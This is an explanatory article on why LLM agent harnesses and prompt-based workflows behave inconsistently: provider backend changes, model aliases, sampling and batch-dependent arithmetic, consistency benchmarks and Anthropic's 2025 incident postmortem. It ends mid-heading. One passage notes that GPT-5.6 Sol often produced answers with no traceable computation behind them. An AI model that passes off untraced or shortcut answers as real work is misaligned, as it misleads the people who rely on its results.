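# Reliability of LLM agent harnesses and prompt-based workflows: behaviour changes after provider updates, variation between runs, and models' reports on themselves

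## What a harness is and what can change beneath it

A large language model only produces text. To use one for tasks such as repairing a program or sorting a mailbox, people connect it to software that shows it files and earlier messages, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back. This software is called a harness, or a scaffold in some papers, and a model and its harness together make an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Many people build on them with little more than written text, such as standing instructions, a checklist or a fixed order of steps. A repeatable procedure of this sort, whose behaviour depends mainly on written instructions to a model, is called a prompt-based workflow.

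The person who writes an agent's instructions controls only a small part of the system that carries them out. The model runs on the provider's computers, the makers of the harness revise it every few days, and the same instructions can give a good result one day and a poor one another. You need to know what lies between the instruction and the action to tell whether the provider changed something or the difference is ordinary variation between runs, and to judge whether to believe the model's reports that the work is done or that the instructions help.

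*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts. These control what the model sees; manage its working text; run the loop of steps; carry out actions; store files and progress; and check results and enforce rules. The model alone determines none of these things, so two people who use "the same model" in different harnesses are running different systems. The useful unit is therefore the configuration, meaning the combination of model version, settings, instructions, tools and harness version. The backend is everything the provider runs behind the model's name.

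### One request, from instruction file to finished action

Suppose a developer keeps a file with the line "Run the tests before every commit" and types a request to fix a date error on her company's invoices. The harness puts both into one long document, which begins with the system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. The system prompt is standing text in which the maker of the harness tells the model its role and how to behave. The model processes the document as tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once; Anthropic lists one million for its current models. Long jobs can still fill the window or make it expensive to use. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary, and the model continues without whatever the summary omits.

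The harness sends settings with the document, including the model's name and usually an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts.

The package then reaches the provider's API, the interface through which outside programs send requests. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the release of GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026 changed how the API preserves earlier reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation, and how it handles the field for top-level instructions. Behind the API, a router picks the machines that will process the request, and safety classifiers screen the traffic. Serving software groups the request with other customers' requests and runs the model on specialised chips.

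The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers that training produced. The model uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The serving software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 3:2 to 9:4, and the likelier token's probability rises to about 69%. At temperatures near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

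Users can no longer set the temperature on the newest models. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra and does not release its logprobs (the logarithms of the token probabilities), so outsiders cannot read the distribution directly either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature parameter for every model. The company advises developers to steer by prompting instead.

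The developer's machine may get back a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the command that runs the tests. The harness checks the call against the permissions she has granted, runs it, adds the output to the document and sends the longer document through every layer again. This can repeat many times for one repaired invoice, until the model returns a closing message without a tool call.

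| Layer | Who controls it, and who else can change it | Would the user be told? |
|---|---|---|
| User instructions | The user; anyone else with access to the files | The files' own history shows it |
| Harness and its system prompt | The maker of the harness; the user has some choice of version | Through a changelog, for those who read it |
| Settings | The user; an organisation's administrators; the maker, through defaults | Partly; administrators' settings can take effect without a prompt |
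| Provider's API | The provider | Through a changelog, and by email before a model retires |
| Routing and safety classifiers | The provider | Anthropic promises no notice |
| Serving software | The provider | Anthropic promises no notice; OpenAI has announced a fix afterwards |
| Hardware | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | No provider's versioning policy offers notice |
| Weights | The provider | The model's name shows it if the name is a snapshot; otherwise a changelog or an email |

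The user's knowledge thins out towards the bottom of the table, with the weights as a partial exception.

### How often the harness itself changes

Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code has seven entries dated between October 30 and November 10, 2026, and several run to dozens of lines. Most of those lines concern sign-in, permissions, billing and display. A minority describe changes to what is sent to the model or to which model receives the request, and these can change results even when the user has changed nothing.

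On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and Claude Code changed saved selections of the previous version, Fable 5.1, to the general name "fable". On individual plans this happened immediately, and users who had chosen 5.1 had to type a command to get it back. On November 3, subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job) had stopped inheriting the session's effort level if they ran on a different model from the main conversation. They used their own model's saved level or default instead.

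Other entries affect the text in the context window. Since November 3, a model that rereads an unchanged file gets the whole file again instead of a short notice that nothing has changed. Since November 9, notifications about background commands have shown the model only the start and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters. On October 30, Anthropic extended idle compaction to two more versions of the product. If a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, the harness summarises it, and the model may continue from the summary when the user returns. On November 6, Anthropic changed a prompt inside what users think of as their own workflows, rewriting what the model is told after safeguards stop a subagent. The model is now told to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user, and is no longer told to do the work itself.

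Even the version number does not fully identify the harness, because Claude Code fetches feature flags, which are switches whose values come from a server. Until the November 6 entry, users could not stop this fetching without also turning off something else. Since October 31, settings that a business customer's copy fetches from Anthropic's API have also applied without an approval prompt.

These changelog entries don't prove that anyone's success rate changed. Anthropic publishes no before-and-after results with them, and some, such as new guidance on default typefaces, will matter to very few people. But even if a user leaves the instruction file alone for two weeks, some other part of the configuration has probably changed. Anthropic deserves credit for making the changelog public, because users can at least search it for possible causes when behaviour changes.

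Some harnesses run on the provider's side. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 10, runs a managed version of the Codex harness and handles compaction for the customer. On October 30 OpenAI made this compaction run in the background by default, and developers who wanted the old behaviour had to set a parameter. According to Google's changelog for its Gemini models, the successor to a hosted agent of May 2026 has dedicated tools for searching files, whereas the older agent used general shell commands. In November OpenAI began selling separately named "healthcare" configurations, each of which pairs a model with a harness for clinical questions. For such products, the model name in the request also covers a harness that the customer does not run.

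### What a model's name guarantees

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. The provider may point an alias at newer versions of a model. A snapshot name, which traditionally includes a date, refers to a single version that the provider offers as fixed.

A model ID's form does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its IDs with the 4.6 generation, and it undertakes not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. A developer who learned in 2025 that undated names are aliases, which was correct then, would now be wrong about `claude-sonnet-4-6`. Claude Code also has its own aliases, and Anthropic's *Model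 configuration* states that its model setting accepts either an alias or a full name.

Some OpenAI model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI re-pointed `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, four times between June 24 and November 24, 2026, and recommends other models for production use. The name `gpt-5.6` points to GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2023, OpenAI said that it would make no changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs, as quoted by a user of its developer forum in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. In a later copy of its API reference, hosted by Apidog, OpenAI advises developers to pin a version and also maintain evals, which are tests of their own application, because the same prompt may work differently from one snapshot to the next.

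Model names are less specific in ChatGPT. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 6 that it was updating the model for paying users. The name stayed the same and Codex kept using the earlier version, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to different models in the two products. OpenAI's accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the versions "July" and "August" to tell them apart.

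Google makes the most cautious promise, saying that its stable models "usually don't change", and recommends them for most production applications. Model names ending in "latest" switch to each new release, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces a Google changelog entry showing that `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19.

A snapshot fixes the weights, but Anthropic states that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks tokens) can change around them, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It tells users who notice a difference on a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The company was much less guarded in April 2024, when Jason Clinton of Anthropic said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison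 (2024)), that every server ran the same file with exactly the same software and that he saw nowhere for drift to occur. The current wording is more believable. Anthropic calls the differences minor, but providers' incident reports contain larger cases.

In September, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The fault had degraded both models' understanding of images, so any baseline taken on visual tasks in those three days reflected it. The fix improved results on those tasks, but the model names stayed the same. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

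Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, it told customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot dated one year earlier, would retire on November 30. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. After retirement, requests return an error on Anthropic's API, and typically on Google's cloud service too. Users therefore can't overlook a retirement, as they can most backend changes, and they have to move to a new configuration and measure its behaviour again.

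So an unchanged snapshot name is good evidence that the weights are the same, weaker evidence that the backend is the same, and no evidence about the harness.

### "It changed", "it varies", "it works", "it says it works"

These four statements are easy to confuse in conversation, and each needs a different comparison. For example, in September the developer with the invoices has her agent attempt the same repair ten times from the same starting files, and eight of the results pass a set of tests that the agent never sees. In November she repeats the experiment and five pass.

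Run-to-run variation means differences between repeated runs of an unchanged configuration on the same task. She looks for it by comparing the runs within one batch. She knew in September that results varied, because two of ten runs of one configuration had failed.

The claim that it changed is a claim of drift, a lasting change in the distribution of outputs that a fixed input produces. To test for drift, she compares September's batch with November's, but ten runs in each are too few. If nothing had changed, the probability of a gap at least this wide would be about 35% by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Even with a convincing gap, she would not know which layer had changed.

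The efficacy of a prompt or harness is the difference it makes to the success rate, compared with running without it. Neither batch measures the instruction file's efficacy, because the file was present in all twenty runs. To measure it, she needs ten more runs in November with the file removed. If five of those also pass, she will have no sign that the file helps, and September's eight out of ten doesn't show that it helped then either.

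Suppose the agent also ends all ten November runs by telling her that the error is fixed. That message is a self-report, and she has to check it against the hidden tests for each run. The tests show that it is false in five of them. If she asks the agent whether the instruction file helped and it says yes, that answer is a second self-report, which she can check only by looking at the runs without the file.

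## Repeated runs of an unchanged configuration

Two of the developer's ten September runs failed, although all ten used the same instructions, model version and harness. A hosted model can answer identical requests differently for two reasons. The serving software picks tokens partly at random, and the arithmetic behind the token probabilities gives slightly different results from one request to the next. Random picking has a much larger effect, but the differences in arithmetic explain why runs still vary at temperature zero, where the random picking stops.

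### Sampling, rounding and other people's requests

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, two runs will pick different ones 48% of the time. Most choices in a text are less evenly split, but an answer of several hundred tokens has enough close choices that two runs rarely match word for word. Users of the newest models cannot turn this variation off because those models do not accept a custom temperature.

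Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent GPT-4o mini, a small older model, the same prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. This ratio was 0.24 at temperature zero and 0.99 at temperature 0.7. Nicholson wrongly interprets the first figure as different outputs "roughly one quarter of the time". Even thirty identical answers would score 0.03, and 0.24 means five to seven distinct texts per prompt, some of which may have differed by a single word. The ratio is a rough measure, but the increase between the two temperatures is large enough to show that sampling causes most of the variation.

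In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* why outputs can still vary at temperature zero. The explanation starts with floating-point numbers, which computers use to store fractions. These numbers keep a fixed count of significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. This rounding means that the order of the additions can change the total.

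Suppose a model's score for the token "due" is the sum of 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 and −0.10, and the computer rounds each result to three significant digits. If it adds from left to right, each 0.04 is lost to rounding and the total is 9.90. If it adds in pairs, the first pair gives 10.0, the second gives −0.06, and the total is 9.94. (The exact answer is 9.98.) If the token "date" scores 9.92, then at temperature zero the software picks "date" after adding from left to right and "due" after adding in pairs. Real serving software usually keeps more digits while it adds, which makes the discrepancies far smaller, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied.

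The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and the software is designed to keep them all in use. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on two cores. If a request is alone, each core adds one pair of numbers, and the software then combines the results. If three other requests arrive with it, each core instead takes whole sums and adds each one from left to right. The batch, meaning the set of requests that the server processes together, therefore affects the arithmetic for a request even when the request's own content is the same. In the example above, the developer's agent would write "due" on a quiet server and "date" on a busier one.

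The usual computations of a language model give identical results when repeated on the same inputs. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by running the same multiplication of two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given for variation between runs, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers, but customers cannot see or control which other requests are batched with theirs.

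To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the splitting must have come later. The company then repeated the test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because that one change removed all the variation.

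Besides batch size, the arithmetic can depend on whether the server cuts a long prompt into pieces and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request or recomputes them (*Vosti*, 2026). Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-network can depend on which other requests are in the batch. A tiny difference can then send a token through different weights. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this when they tested a system that generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation and discards whatever follows a mismatch. It discarded about 24% of tokens with an ordinary model of 32 billion parameters, and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model of similar size.

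Rounding differences on a busy server do not in themselves make results worse. Rounding decides between tokens that the model scored as almost equal, and there is no reason why the token chosen at busy hours should be the worse one. If results are reliably worse every afternoon, they need another explanation.

### What repeatable output costs

The remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling. This is slower because the software can't use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a server with one GPU and a small model normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

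Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely, partly because they use different models and workloads. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of 34%. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. The same release lets the user fix the seed, the starting value for the random draws, so that runs are repeatable even above temperature zero. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested a batch in which only one customer wants repeatable output. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of them required repeatability, the whole batch had to use the slower method and the rate fell to about 415. On much larger models, Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

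Both groups propose methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then verify only the requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast software but pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text, so the order of addition never changes. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant computation, but on a nearly idle server the padding wastes so much work that the method can be slower. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its system increases response time by only about 1.8%. If that holds elsewhere, overhead will no longer be much of a reason to accept variation between runs, but the figure is self-reported and far below what the other groups measured.

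Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the hardware, the software versions and the division of the model across GPUs all stay the same, so the guarantee would not hold if a provider moved traffic between two kinds of chip. A workflow can also be repeatable without being good. If the agent repairs the invoices on eight runs in ten, a fully repeatable server would give the developer the same one of those ten runs every time, and it could be a failure. Adding a comma to her instructions could then give her a different run, because the scores would shift and the near-ties could be decided differently.

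### How one token changes the rest of a run

A model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so a single difference affects everything that follows. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a small open-weight model one at a time, then sent them again under normal load, and compared the answers token by token. For the 80 requests they plot, most answers matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. But after the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens for most requests. This measure exaggerates the difference in meaning, since one inserted word shifts every later token out of place, and two answers that diverge in this way can both be correct.

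Random variation affects an agent more because its text turns into actions, and their results come back into its context. Suppose the developer's agent begins by searching her code, and "date" and "due" are almost equally likely as the search term. A search for "date" finds the function that reads dates for the whole program, whereas a search for "due" finds the template that prints the invoice. The two runs then have different evidence, so one may repair the function and the other may patch the template. The runs can end with different programs even if they make no further random choices.

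Longer outputs are more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing (an invented rate), a 500-token answer would stay unchanged about 95% of the time, but an agent's run of 20,000 tokens only about 14% of the time. Variation that hardly matters in a chat can therefore be routine in an agent. Tools add further variation, for example when a website changes or a network request times out.

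### pass@k and pass^k

A single success rate doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread, so researchers use two measures over repeated runs of the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits someone who can check the results and keep a good one. pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, and it suits someone who has to rely on every run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests.

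To estimate either, the tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula finds the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures and subtracts it from one. The second gives the share of groups in which every run succeeded. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs in a group succeed is exactly the probability the tester wants to know, so the average over all groups is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low in the long run. The tester needs at least k runs of each task and averages the estimates over tasks to score a whole benchmark.

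The invoice task succeeded in eight of ten runs. Both runs succeeded in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.98. Raising the success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, and the error grows with k. For k = 2 this gives 0.64, but for k = 8 it gives 0.17, while the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 0.02. Ten runs are still too few to say much about eight successes in a row, because the unbiased estimate of pass^8 would have been 0.20 with nine successes and 1 with ten.

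Variation between runs matters because two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose agent A succeeds on every task with probability 0.9, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |

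A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents about the same score. If a test can catch bad results, Agent A is the better choice, since a second or third attempt will nearly always work. Retrying doesn't help Agent B, but its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent B is much safer for unattended work on the tasks it can do, since Agent A will fail at least once in most series of eight runs.

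Gupta gives the rule that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k when runs are independent. The rule holds for one task, but applying it to a benchmark average treats every agent as Agent A, with the same chance of success on every task. Real agents lie somewhere between Agent A and Agent B. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 87 professional tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of individual runs. The power rule would put its chance of passing five in a row at about 0.03%, but it passed all five runs on 13.8% of the tasks. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time, whereas Agent B would have passed all 24 every time.

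### What repeated runs of agents have found

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined the steps that agents take. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks ranged from finding Alice's email and sending her a message to answering "What should I focus on this week?" Ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and a calculator, always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the models. The temperature was 1.0, the usual default.

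Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs and gave each pair two scores from 0 to 1. Tool-sequence similarity is based on the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list. The score is one minus this fraction. If one run searches the mail, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another omits the lookup, the pair scores two-thirds. Argument consistency compares the inputs to the tools at each step, and is the number of matching inputs divided by the number of distinct inputs across both runs. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text score one-half.

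Consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so the agents mostly followed the same procedure but varied more in the arguments they used. Their closing messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Vague tasks made the arguments less consistent, with an average of 0.52 against 0.72 for clear tasks. The models did not differ significantly on arguments, though Llama 3.3 70B was much less consistent than the rest on tool sequences. Yagubyan concludes that people should clarify their tasks before they switch models. This is sensible advice, but the evidence comes from four vague tasks and from models that are now old.

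Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred within the first two steps, and proposed that a monitor could check only those. But the tasks were short, averaging three tool calls for the hard ones and about two for the easy ones, so there was little room for late differences. An agent that takes hundreds of steps to repair a program could behave quite differently.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covered more models and harder tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. From τ-bench they took only the 26 airline tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Their consistency score has three parts:

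- **Outcome consistency** asks whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the score is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1.
- **Trajectory consistency** compares the actions. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order.
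- **Resource consistency** measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages the results and converts the average so that 1 means no variation. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

Outcome consistency was low for all models on both benchmarks. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Their use of tokens and computing varied a great deal, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which also covers things like robustness to rewording, improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

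The researchers set the temperature to zero so they could attribute any remaining variation to causes other than sampling, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their variation includes ordinary sampling. Running each task only five times also slightly overstates the consistency of an unsteady agent. An agent that succeeded on every task exactly half the time should have an outcome consistency of 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because uneven results occur by chance. Rabanser and colleagues also thank several readers for finding a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier version, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

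Sediqin and colleagues tested newer models on longer jobs. They ran five models in the same harness on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work graded by programs. Each model attempted each task five times, and a task counted as varied if its results fell into more than one of three bands: pass, partial and fail. The researchers left out runs that broke down for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit. They also ran the grading programs five times on the same output and got the same result every time, which rules out grading as a source of the variation.

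Their second benchmark was Terminal-Bench, whose 66 tasks run in a computer's command line. They used public results from five models, again with five runs per task, and each submission had its own harness. One column of the table gives the share of all 50 Agents' Last Exam tasks whose results varied. The other two columns count the tasks that the model passed in its officially scored run but whose repeats neither all passed nor all stayed in another single band.

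| Model | Agents' Last Exam: tasks that varied | Agents' Last Exam: passes that varied | Terminal-Bench: passes that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 4 of 18 | 11 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 5 of 20 | 12 of 34 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | 3 of 18 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 3 of 13 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 5 of 15 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison | 13 of 47 |
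| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison | 11 of 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison | 21 of 43 |

A model's consistency between runs seems to depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of variation on Agents' Last Exam, yet more than half of its Terminal-Bench passes did not hold on repeated runs. Newer versions were not reliably more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. Depending on the model, 27.3% to 42.4% of all Terminal-Bench tasks switched between pass and fail, so the problem persists in models newer than those in the two earlier studies.

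The repeats also show that ordinary variation can easily look like decline. Where a task's results varied and the official run had passed, the repeats scored lower on average for every model. Where the official run had failed, the repeats tended to score higher, and over all tasks the changes almost cancelled out. This is regression to the mean. A striking result is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. People often adopt a workflow because it worked impressively the first time, so later runs are likely to be worse even if the provider changes nothing.

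Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 through two separate series. In the larger one, 25.3% of the 87 tasks varied between runs. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46% did. At the larger series' rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have varied, but 23 did. The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of runs and recommend more. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, which is more than three standard deviations if the tasks are treated as independent. The researchers balanced the 50 tasks by difficulty and earlier result, which may account for part of it. A change in Anthropic's backend between the two series could also produce the same gap. Estimates of how much an agent varies are therefore uncertain, and a developer can't assume that one made in a single week will hold later.

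### Whether variation predicts failure

Yagubyan scored all 1,140 runs for correctness, and 77% succeeded. The success rate was 90% for the combinations of model and task with the more consistent tool sequences and 61% for the less consistent ones. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success. According to Yagubyan, Mehta and colleagues had already found that inconsistency predicted failure in agents that answer questions by searching.

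Hard tasks could make agents both less consistent and less successful. Yagubyan compares groups of ten runs, and a difficult task could produce a widely varying group with many failures even if the unusual runs within it failed no more often than the usual ones. The paper nonetheless recommends flagging any single run that departs from a reference sequence. That may well work, but showing that it does would require comparing runs within the same task. The evidence does support taking a closer look at a task before automating it if ten runs take very different routes, and this check requires no answer key.

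An agent can consistently fail or take shortcuts, so consistency alone doesn't show that it works well. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. Their measure of outcome consistency also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent of the five models, but Sediqin and colleagues could find no traceable computation behind the answers in about half of its runs, the highest share of any model.

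Different routes to a correct result are often harmless. In Yagubyan's study, one run might search for "Alice" and another for "alice" and get the same contact. The correctness rules ignored such differences but checked inputs that matter, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting. The finding that arguments don't predict failure therefore applies to the wording of searches and messages, and an agent that sends an invoice to a different address on each run is still a concern.

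Gupta's benchmark goes further and scores a travel booking only by the final state of the database, where the right passenger must have a confirmed reservation, regardless of the route the agent took. This is fair to an agent that finds an unusual but valid route, but an incomplete check can miss mistakes made along the way. For example, a test that looks up one reservation would miss a second one that the agent made by mistake.

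The run that patches the invoice template and the run that changes the date function may both pass the developer's hidden tests, but the second also alters every other document that uses the function. If her tests cover those documents, she can let the agent choose how to make the repair. Otherwise, the variation matters even when all ten runs pass. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent is harder to audit for compliance when its sequence of actions varies between runs, and that unpredictable costs make budgeting harder. They accept that people may not want the same sequence of actions every time in open-ended creative work.

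## What providers' incident reports show

A customer can measure how much results vary by repeating a task, but only the provider can see which server handled a request and how that server's software picked the tokens. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published what it found in its own systems, and OpenAI did the same in October 2025. All three investigations began with user complaints, when the company's own tests showed little or nothing wrong.

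### Misrouting and faulty token selection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The symptoms differed between models and platforms. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It also sells the models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and aims for the same quality everywhere.

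One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. From August 5, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing (how a provider spreads requests across its servers) sent many more there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers set up for long documents handled short ones badly.

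About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because an agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 45 requests would give a 30% chance of at least one error, and an agent can send that many in a single job. But the errors came in clusters, because routing was "sticky" and a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users had problems for a whole session while others saw nothing unusual, and their public reports contradicted each other.

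The risk also depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic began rolling out corrected routing on September 4 and finished on its own platform on September 16.

The corrupted output began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up generation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. A few people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Its deployment process now includes a test for unexpected characters.

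The remaining fault was in the code that selects tokens. Before picking a token, Anthropic's software ranks the candidates and discards the least likely, typically keeping enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that on TPUs the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens highest. For example, if one step records the highest probability as 0.6004 and another rounds the same token's probability to 0.600, software that keeps only tokens reaching the recorded maximum will discard the token it should have picked. Anthropic added a workaround for this case.

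In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, called approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

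Anthropic confirmed the top-k fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient. This switch could also slightly change the output, and Anthropic warned that customers who set their own cut-off for unlikely tokens might in rare cases need to adjust it.

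A busy server usually changes answers without making them worse, but this fault is an exception. Batch size depends on traffic, so quality could have fallen at certain levels of load. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This may well be true of its intentions, but a bug can still make quality fall with load.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely change, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and has promised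 to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### OpenAI's search for a single cause

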